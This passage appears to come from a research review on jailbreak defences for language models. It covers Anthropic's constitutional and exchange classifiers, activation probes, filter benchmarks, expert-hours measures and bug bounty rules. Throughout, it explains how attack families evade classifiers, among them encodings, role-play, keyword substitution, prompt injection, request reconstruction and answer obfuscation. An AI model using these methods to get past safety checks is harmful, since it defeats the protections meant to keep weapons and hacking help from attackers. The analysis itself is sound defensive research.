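The figure in the first row is surprisingly low, since nothing in that system should refuse. Sharma and colleagues think that participants trying to get past the safeguards had changed the meaning of their questions so much that even a model that didn't refuse seldom gave a useful answer. Refusal training made little difference to the results on these prompts, perhaps because the rewording had already removed most of what the model would have refused.

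The input classifier accounts for most of the improvement here, but this doesn't show that it is more important than the output classifier in general. The team reported no result for the output classifier alone, and whichever layer comes first catches the attacks that are easy to detect.

### Ten thousand synthetic attacks

For its second test, Anthropic built an improved system to guard an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The developers wrote a longer list of permitted topics, used more varied training data and based the classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

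Anthropic's researchers generated about 10,000 attacks by combining published jailbreaks, methods their own testers had found, and changes such as ciphers, translation and rewording. They kept only prompts that drew harmful answers from a model without refusal training. This removed the kind of attack that had dominated the bug bounty, in which rewording made the question harmless. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. With the classifiers, no single method got Claude to answer all ten test questions.

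Over half of the attacks used methods that were not in the classifiers' training data. The output classifiers caught these unfamiliar attacks more often than familiar ones, while the input classifiers caught them less often. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the methods were new only to the input classifiers, because the answers still resembled those in the training data. Unfamiliar jailbreaks also tended to make the main model's answers worse and perhaps more suspicious. This is the study's most direct evidence that checking the answer protects against unanticipated attacks, as long as the answer is readable.

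An answer stopped partway might still reveal too much. When the team cut each answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it, 117 of 10,000 attacks had already produced harmful information.

These classifiers added much less computation and caused far fewer refusals than the prototype. They used 23.7% more computation than running without them and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations on Claude.ai, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000. But many of those conversations had nothing to do with chemistry. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, and they wrongly flagged 26% of the questions in a very difficult chemistry set.

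The 4.4% figure is weak evidence of how the system would fare against people who have time to study it. Some of the synthetic attacks targeted classifiers in general, but none could change in response to this system's refusals. The developers also used their collection of jailbreaks to choose the classifiers' thresholds, which may have improved the result slightly.

### The public demo

Anthropic then opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 exchanges. All of them got past the first question, so getting one forbidden answer was evidently much easier than finding a strategy that worked for all eight.

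Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, and four participants passed all eight in the last two days. One of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline universal jailbreak, which needed changes for some questions and, for the last question, parts of the answer in the prompt. The other two passed every question but used more than one strategy.

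Anthropic named four groups of strategies as the most successful in the demo: encodings, role-play, replacing harmful keywords with innocent ones, and prompt injection. All four existed before these classifiers, but at least some of them now served a different purpose.

Encodings show the change most clearly. In 2023, attackers used Base64 mainly to disguise the request. Sharma and colleagues report that demo participants used ciphers and encodings to get around the output classifier, so they now mainly needed to hide the answer, as we would expect from Glukhov's argument. Some of these codes must also have got past an input classifier trained on attempts to set up a code, which shows that banning codes is easier than recognising every one.

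Word substitution also looks like a response to the classifiers. Replacing the name of a dangerous chemical with that of an everyday substance can disguise both the question and the answer. Bounty participants had done something similar by choosing vaguer terms, and so had the human testers in 2024 who noticed that circuit breakers reacted to particular words. People seem to try substitutions like these whenever a defence is sensitive to vocabulary.

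Role-play more likely carried over from attacks on earlier defences. Claude could still refuse by itself, so participants needed a way to overcome its refusals. They often put the role-play in the system prompt. Using role-play to get the model to comply would work well with a disguise that got past the classifiers, though Anthropic doesn't say how often people combined them. Role-play may also have helped make dangerous text look like fiction.

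Prompt injection, which means planting text that a model mistakes for instructions, is the hardest attack to categorise. It resembles the older attempts to override a model's instructions. But the classifiers were also language models, so participants could have aimed the planted text at the classifiers, at Claude or at both.

Anthropic published no counts for these groups and no record of what the same people would have tried without classifiers. Encodings may have been common among the successes because the output classifier blocked other attacks, or because experienced jailbreakers already preferred them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign comparable people to models with or without classifiers and compare their successful attacks. The bounty doesn't provide that comparison because it also had classifiers and used a different system and different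 questions.

The conditions also favoured the attackers. They could check with an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although on a live service it could have investigated persistent users and retrained the classifiers after a successful attack. But the demo covered only chemical weapons, which helped the defence. A classifier can use quite specific knowledge of a subject that narrow, and one that also had to cover fraud, harassment and malicious software might make more mistakes.

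### Ready-made filters against published attacks

Most developers don't have Anthropic's classifiers and rely on general-purpose filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six such filters with ten published attacks and seven main models. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The study appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 Association for Computational Linguistics conference.

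The table gives their results for GPT-4o with Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta. One of the attacks, CodeChameleon, presents requests as encrypted programming tasks.

| Attack | Success without a filter | Prompt flagged | Answer flagged | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 54% | 38% | 25% | 48% |
| TAP | 41% | 63% | 21% | 28% |
| DrAttack | 36% | 66% | 75% | 17% |
| CodeChameleon | 71% | 39% | 85% | 13% |
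| ReNeLLM | 76% | 90% | 93% | 3% |
| Crescendo | 43% | 95% | 11% | 4% |

The last column is an upper limit on success against the complete system. It includes many attempts that the model refused, because the filter is unlikely to flag a polite refusal. Even so, the ranking changes. ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon were the two strongest attacks on the unprotected model, but with the filter in place they could succeed at most 3% and 13% of the time. PAIR's limit was 48%, although its real rate may have been much lower.

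CodeChameleon shows why it helps to check both prompts and answers. Llama Guard flagged 39% of its encrypted prompts but 85% of the answers, which were presumably easier to read. The gap was larger for OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged 10% of the prompts and 59% of the answers. An output classifier can catch an encoded request that gets a plain answer, so attackers who know about the classifier have a reason to encode the answer as well. This is consistent with the success of encodings in Anthropic's demo.

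A more capable input filter can catch many of the attacks that weaker filters miss. When Xin and colleagues used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a filter, it flagged 97% of the CodeChameleon prompts. This supports the 2023 warning that a filter must be able to decode what the main model can decode. But in a timing test, o3 took about seven seconds and cost about a cent per conversation, while Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds.

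Xin's team concludes that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter. This conclusion needs caution because one of the six filters, Meta's PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request. PromptGuard flagged nearly all TAP prompts in Xin's tests but let most of them through in tests by Chu and colleagues, so the two teams may have used different settings or interpreted its labels differently. The broader finding holds without PromptGuard, since o3 let few of the attacks through. o3 wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless requests and Llama Guard 6%, though many of the harmless requests were deliberately borderline, such as one for a history of bomb technology.

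Llama Guard caught some multi-turn attacks much better than others. It caught nearly all Crescendo conversations in Xin's tests, because the harmful purpose had become visible by the end. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which tests filters that run on encrypted data, reports that Llama Guard cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 13% to 2%, but that of ActorAttack, another multi-turn method, only from 16.3% to 16.2%. Whether an attack takes several messages therefore seems to matter less than whether any of them, or the conversation as a whole, looks harmful.

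Different filters also miss different attacks. In the *HE-Guardrail* tests, Llama Guard let through 3% of GCG prompts and 21% of AutoDAN prompts. GradSafe, a filter that examines a model's internal response to a prompt, let through 77% of the GCG prompts and 4% of the AutoDAN ones. Switching from one filter to the other would change which of the two attacks worked better, even if the overall catch rate stayed the same.

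Xin's attacks were mostly designed to overcome a model's refusals, not to get past a filter. The study therefore shows how many existing jailbreaks a filter stops when it first appears, while Anthropic's bounty and demo show what people do once they know it is there. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows how much a safeguard's measured strength can depend on the attack used to test it. A search that evolved prompts, with a median of 720 tries per request, got past a guard classifier 3% of the time. An attack driven by a language model succeeded 19% of the time with a median of only 24 tries. The other safeguards tested held up much better against the language model than against the evolving search. A test using only the evolving search would have ranked the classifier as the best safeguard, even though its rating depended most on the choice of attack.

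## What happened when classifiers were rebuilt against the surviving attacks?

After the public demo of February 2025, Anthropic kept testing classifiers of the same design and found two broad kinds of attack that still got past them. It changed the design to counter them, then paid people to attack the new versions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the clearest public record of a defence, the attacks that survived it and the redesign that followed. The whole team worked at Anthropic, so the account is not independent.

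### Two blind spots

Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into pieces and hid them in harmless material, such as the source code of a program. They got past the input classifier because it checked the prompt before the model had put the pieces together, when there was no readable request to flag. Where the output classifier would have flagged a plain answer, attackers also had the model disguise its answer.

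Output obfuscation worked because the output classifier never saw the prompt. Attackers told the model, for example, to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, or to answer in riddles and metaphors, and only the prompt showed what the words stood for. A classifier can recognise other disguises, such as Base64, without seeing the prompt.

The surviving attacks were mostly familiar ideas, since participants in the demo had already used encodings and word substitution. These attacks now targeted the gap between two classifiers that each saw half of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues describe what could get through, but they give no counts for either kind of attack, so their account doesn't show what attackers mostly tried.

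### One classifier for the whole exchange

The new design replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with its prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, as Sharma and colleagues' input classifier did, then rescores the conversation after each batch of tokens the model writes. An answer about food flavourings looks much more suspicious alongside the instruction to use those words for reagents. Reconstruction attacks are also easier to catch, because the model often reassembles the request at the start of its reply, in a form that resembles the ciphers Anthropic had already trained its classifiers to block.

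Cunningham's team ran an ordinary input classifier on the answers as well as the prompts, with no special training. This gave the classifier more information about every attack, including ones nobody had collected yet, whereas retraining gives a classifier examples of a new attack.

However, the redesign also used a more capable model to check the answers, which may account for some of the improvement. In the old system, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5 read the prompts and a smaller model read the answers. In the new one, the Haiku classifier read both, which raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

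### Making the check cheap enough to use

To reduce the cost, the team put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, about 10% of traffic. It costs roughly a third as much per exchange. If the larger classifier costs 1 per exchange, the two-stage cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

with the first stage accounting for about 77% of the total. A false alarm in the first stage costs some computation but doesn't block the user, so the team could make that stage very sensitive. They set it to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's own collections. The weak point is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second. With newer base models and other savings, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier.

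The final version used an even cheaper first stage, a linear probe. This is a simple formula applied to the activations that the main model computes anyway while it reads and writes. At each token t, the probe computes a score

z_t = W·a_t + b,

where a_t is the list of activations and training sets W and b. A higher score means the exchange looks more harmful. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not condemn a whole exchange.

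Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a complete exchange, while the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Two conversations may open with the same harmless lines before one of them turns to weapons. If every token counted equally, training would push the score for those shared lines towards "half likely to be harmful". The team therefore weighted the tokens:

L = Σ w_t · L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s).

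z̄_t is the averaged score, and σ turns it into a probability. The label y and the loss L_BCE are the same as for the 2025 output classifier, except that y now describes the whole exchange. The sum in w_t runs over all tokens s. Tokens with high scores dominate the loss, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless without being penalised if the exchange later turns harmful. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange produces a large loss, which suits a filter that cuts the answer off at the first alarm.

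The team estimates that running the probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose attempts were not in the training data, the best probe let through around 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

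Those results are probably slightly too favourable, because the team tested the combination on the same data they used to choose its weights, and the attackers had no chance to adapt their prompts to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

A probe should still help against disguised requests, because the main model has to interpret such a request to answer it, and the probe can use the activations from that process. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output.

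In the production system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic to the separate classifier. The final verdict weighted the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

### What the red teams found

The team paid people to attack each version in turn, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them and each answer scored at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards.

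| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (production) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

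The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but it is based on only two discoveries. If both systems were equally vulnerable and the 15 discoveries were independent, each discovery would have about a 25% chance (226/921) of involving the exchange classifier. A split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier, with two or fewer of the 15 discoveries, would then occur about one time in four.

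The evidence is stronger if we pool the three systems that judge whole exchanges. Together they had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a split that favourable only about one time in 22. But the systems were not all tested under the same conditions. Before testing the cascade, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading schemes, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The discoveries also may not be independent, since one skilled person can find several.

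The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

The times also suggest that the exchange classifier was harder to get past. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The difference is large, but a single discovery gives little idea of how long the next one would take.

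Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a bounty winner therefore reflects who entered and what tools they had. Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,736 hours, but they also made fewer attempts on it than on any of the other systems.

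Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% of traffic in the 2025 system to 0.05%. Compared with the team's later version of the separate classifiers, which refused 0.073%, the fall is about a third, so the gain in convenience is smaller than this headline figure suggests. The production system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

Cunningham's team explains which attacks beat the old design but doesn't sort the eight serious vulnerabilities in the new ones by attack family. This is the main gap in the evidence on which jailbreaks survive, because we can't tell whether those eight involved better versions of reconstruction and obfuscation or something else.

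### What a disguise costs the attacker

An attack that gets past a filter is of little use if the model then gives a wrong answer. Cunningham's team measured how two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The lower score is only slightly better than guessing, which would score about 25% because each question has four options.

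This loss also affects which jailbreaks attackers keep using. The classifiers had blocked many attacks that left the request and answer readable, and the disguises that survived made the model less competent. Attackers who wanted a correct procedure therefore had a reason to abandon some disguises and keep others, but only if they could tell which answers were wrong. Experts often could, but a novice might follow bad instructions without realising it and so have no reason to switch to a better jailbreak.

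The gap between 32.3% and 49% worried Cunningham and colleagues. Because some disguises damage the model less than others, a provider can't count on the damage as an additional safeguard. Attackers can look for less damaging disguises, and the team thinks they would probably find some.

A later Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the loss is shrinking anyway. The team applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them harmless science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 of them used ciphers. To avoid underestimating an attacker, the team tried ten ways of asking the questions with each jailbreak and kept the best result. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to think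 for as long as possible.

Much of the difference between models came from how well they decoded ciphers. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and in a check of transcripts from three models, successful decoding correlated closely with correct answers. Every model above Haiku lost less than a tenth of its accuracy under jailbreaks without ciphers, such as role-play. The kind of progress that first made Base64 attacks possible now lets attackers disguise requests with less loss of accuracy.

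Jailbreaks reduce performance more on tasks that need reasoning than on those that need recall. Across the models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and by 12.0% on a biology test that depends mostly on knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, they reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on a task that required it to take a series of actions by itself. Attackers who disguise a request for a long piece of work may therefore still get much worse results.

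The loss also differs between attack families. Zhu and colleagues cite 2025 tests of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku by Nikolić and colleagues. Many-example prompts caused almost no loss, while PAIR and TAP, which had held up better than most methods against patches and adversarial training, caused losses of over 90% in some cases. If the result applies more widely, tests that measure only whether a model complied have overstated the danger of these two methods.

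An average over 28 jailbreaks can mislead in the other direction, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The loss of capability matters only for the ones that do. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated attack published in February 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It got past the deployed exchange classifier on 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. With other jailbreaks that often succeeded, the loss ranged from about a tenth to a third. Zhu's team recommends that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to reduce a model's capability when they argue that it is safe to release.

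The study is limited to one company's models and assumes that a jailbreak affects harmful questions in the same way as harmless ones. The evasion test used only 25 prompts. But a single effective attack that preserves answer quality is enough to show that disguise need not reduce it.

### Expert hours as a measure of robustness

If testers can eventually break every system, the effort they needed is more informative than their success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses effort as a measure. The institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

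The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The later one had a stronger defence. Breaking it took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak.

That progress covers a narrow area. In a talk from the same month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the institute put the time needed for a jailbreak at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute also found that some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most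 of the differences to how much work a company puts into its defences.

Expert hours are easier to interpret than a success rate on a fixed list of prompts, since the experts can adapt. But the figure depends on which experts take part, whether they already know a related attack, and how many questions they must get the model to answer. It also measures only the time spent finding a universal jailbreak. Once somebody has found one, reusing it takes very little time until the provider blocks it.

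Bounty figures can also mislead because the reported time usually comes from the people who succeeded. The person who found the only serious vulnerability in Anthropic's production system took 30 hours, but all participants together spent about 1,736 hours. A lone expert might take 30 hours as the effort needed to break the system, but the total is a closer estimate for someone hiring testers without knowing which ones would succeed.

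### Newer models in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic applied the same design to requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. If the system blocks a request, the older, less capable Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic trained the classifier partly on attacks from its own automated attackers, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent.

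The UK AI Security Institute tested these safeguards before release. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute warned against comparing these times with its results for other models, because it had to adapt its methods quickly to a new setting.

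Anthropic's paid contests produced fewer successes. By 5 June, people had made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8, which had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic estimates that this took around 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked for a single task, but no universal one. Another 2,000 attempts on Fable 5 all failed. But participants couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block or use highly automated attacks. Automation was one of the advantages of the experts who had broken the earlier cascade.

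The new system was also harder to break in tests without those restrictions. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could reset a conversation and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 under its ordinary safeguards, and 5% with Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about five days trying Boundary Point Jailbreaking on nearly the same safeguards. It got some answers to single questions but found no universal jailbreak.

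Anthropic says testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 by its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That claim depends on the company's definition of the term, which covers only attacks that unlock most or all hacking tasks, including long ones. The institute's early jailbreak fell short of that definition, but it might have met one based only on single questions. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

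The news site The Decoder reported that the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had identified, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't confirm how well the final version worked because the deployed system had a configuration problem.

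Anthropic's draft severity scale of July 2026 uses a broader measure than hours. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they couldn't get from existing tools, works on many tasks, takes little skill to use and is easy to obtain. It scores lower on added ability if only some of the answers are correct and an expert must identify them. A disguise that makes the model less competent therefore counts as less severe, even if it always gets past the filter.

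Robustness also depends on how many harmless requests a provider will block, so hours for two systems are hard to compare without their false alarm rates. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and spent the following weeks rewriting its rules to allow more legitimate work. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak in the scale's highest category. It also says it deliberately kept a wide safety margin around hacking, and that the classifiers still block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

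## What kinds of attack do bug bounties and contests bring out?

Much of the evidence about Anthropic's classifiers comes from people the company paid to attack them. Paid attackers look for jailbreaks that earn a reward, so what they find depends on the rules as well as on the defence. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks may turn up few narrow ones, even if narrow ones are easy to find.

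### Software flaws and jailbreaks

The bounties with the widest access usually exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's programme on the platform HackerOne covers flaws in its code and infrastructure. Its May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, which researchers can report by email instead. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse risks that aren't ordinary software flaws, but it also excludes jailbreaks. It pays, for example, for ways of evading account bans and for planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time.

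A software flaw usually has a cause that engineers can find and remove, and Anthropic's bounty rules rely on this. The company pays one bounty for all vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause, and if two people report the same flaw, it pays only the first. Anthropic also warns that it is working on a broad fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool, and may treat new reports of these as duplicates.

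Jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent of a software bug's underlying cause, so ten role-play prompts could count as ten findings or as one, depending on whether the judge counts templates or families. Paying for each family rather than each template would encourage people to look for something new instead of continuing to reword what already worked.

### The terms of the main programmes

The jailbreak bounties of 2025 and 2026 were mostly private and concerned with weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited people to attack classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later that month the company moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

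OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. The company repeated the challenge in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and, with five questions, in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, it turned the series into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026).

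Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company that tests models for AI developers, runs a public contest platform called the Arena. Kahn (2026) describes the Arena's new format in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

| Programme | Who may enter | What counts as success | Reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited researchers, including applicants | A universal jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Up to $25,000 | Not stated in the announcement |
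| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | Invited testers and vetted applicants | One prompt that gets answers to all ten questions | $25,000 for the first; $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts | Confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Invited testers and vetted applicants | One prompt that gets answers to all five questions | $25,000 for the first | Confidentiality agreement |
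| OpenAI, ongoing, July 2026 | Accepted applicants | A universal jailbreak in biology | $50,000 | Confidentiality agreement |
| Gray Swan's Arena, October 2026 (Kahn) | The public | Hijacking an AI agent through text it reads during a task | $300,000 in total | Agreements reported only for private contests |

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for possible jailbreaks related to hacking. Otherwise, the companies' bounties concentrate on the subjects they defend most heavily. They provide little evidence about jailbreaks for fraud or harassment, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that jailbreaking a model can take minutes instead of hours for requests outside biology.

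The same people also tend to return. Anthropic started its 2025 bounty with participants from the year before, and OpenAI did not make applicants to its GPT-5.5 programme reapply in July. Experienced attackers probably bring their favourite methods, so similar findings from one year to the next may be due to the people rather than the defence.

### What the rules encourage

A prize for a universal jailbreak requires one template that works on every question in the set. If a template works on each question 90% of the time, and its successes are independent, it will work on all of five questions 59% of the time and all of ten questions 35% of the time. Participants therefore gain more from making one template reliable than from finding another that works on only some questions. This favours templates that work with any payload over tricks that depend on the subject, such as code words chosen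 for one chemical.

OpenAI's rules also require the prompt to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation, which seems to favour a self-contained template over a conversation that escalates gradually. Nearly all the successful human attacks in Scale AI's 2024 test used more than one message, so a model could withstand OpenAI's challenge and still be weak against long conversations.

In the GPT-5 programme, a team could win $10,000 by using different prompts for different questions. The GPT-5.5 programme listed no such prize, though OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success.

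Paying only the first finder discourages cooperation. Under the GPT-5 rules, someone close to a solution would risk $25,000 by sharing a useful idea with a rival. The rules also listed no reward for a second universal jailbreak, even if it used a different method, so participants might find two weaknesses and report only one. Anthropic did not limit its 2025 reward for verified universal jailbreaks to the first, which gave people more reason to report another one.

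The size of the reward affects who takes part. When Anthropic tested its production classifiers, participants spent about 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. Even if it had earned $35,000, the largest reward in the series, they would have averaged about $20 an hour. Many people with the necessary skills can earn more elsewhere. An unclaimed prize may therefore mean that the defence is strong, or that few capable people thought the prize worth pursuing. OpenAI doubled its reward without giving a reason.

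### What the results show so far

Published results support the general idea that bounty and contest rules influence which attacks people look for, but they only weakly test the specific predictions. Anthropic's 2024 bounty offered a large prize for "novel, universal" jailbreaks. Nobody found a universal one, but the scoring did influence what people submitted, as the reports that scored well mostly exploited the grading.

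Anthropic later shifted its rewards towards universal jailbreaks, before the two-stage cascade was tested. This shift doesn't show any more clearly how rewards affect the attacks people submit, because the company changed the classifiers at the same time.

The company 0DIN runs a bounty programme for several kinds of AI weakness and pays for each finding according to its severity and impact. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that when the company reran its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Claude models, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

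We would expect a programme that pays for each finding to produce a large catalogue, but Hall doesn't sort the entries by family, so the 130 could include many versions of a few ideas. Hall also doesn't give the catalogue's total size, so we can't calculate a success rate.

The counts are still some evidence of how well attacks transfer from one model to the next. The number that worked fell by only 30% between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so most of the attacks probably survived that upgrade. The drop to 11 is harder to interpret because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch, which cut the test short. Hall calls 11 a minimum for this reason. 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing that such tests are useful.

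Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that participants in the company's first Arena contest, in September 2024, jailbroke models from every developer. They often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants could usually break them within about a day. This matches the evidence that robustness depends heavily on how much work a developer puts into it, but it doesn't show which strategies participants used.

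The Arena has since shifted its prizes to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or forum post that an AI agent will read. The victim is usually the agent's user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI contributed prize money to the Arena's $300,000 contest on these attacks in October 2026.

A comparison of Arena submissions from 2024 and 2026 would therefore probably show a sharp shift from persuasive prompts to planted text. That shift would not be evidence of better defences against jailbreaks, because the organisers and sponsors had set a different task.

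The participants are changing too. The most successful attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson says that attacks on agents take more technical skill, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. The Arena's online community had about 15,000 members, and he says the number hasn't fallen, but only because the company worked to keep them interested. Gray Swan now offers easier challenges and training certificates for beginners. A contest that attracts more programmers and fewer people like the lawyer may bring out different attacks even if the models stay the same.

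### From a report to a fix

The best-documented case of a reported attack leading to a fix began outside any bounty. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws.

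The security specialist Katie Moussouris gave a similar description to Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, whose article Willison (2026) quotes. She said Fable had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and that some manual steps followed. She thought the model was working as intended for defence.

The US government took the report much more seriously. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

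Accounts differ on what led to the order. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes it to reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, and to Anthropic's failure to fix the problem and disable access immediately. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Hall blames a post by an independent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator. Anthropic's later account also cites the Amazon report, so Hall's version is less likely.

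Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same things without the technique. It found that the older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Under the severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards, a jailbreak that takes attackers no further than their existing tools scores zero for capability gain, and the scoring stops there. By this scale, the report that led to Fable 5 being taken offline probably belonged at or near the bottom.

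Anthropic nevertheless trained its new classifier. Staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extremely strong.

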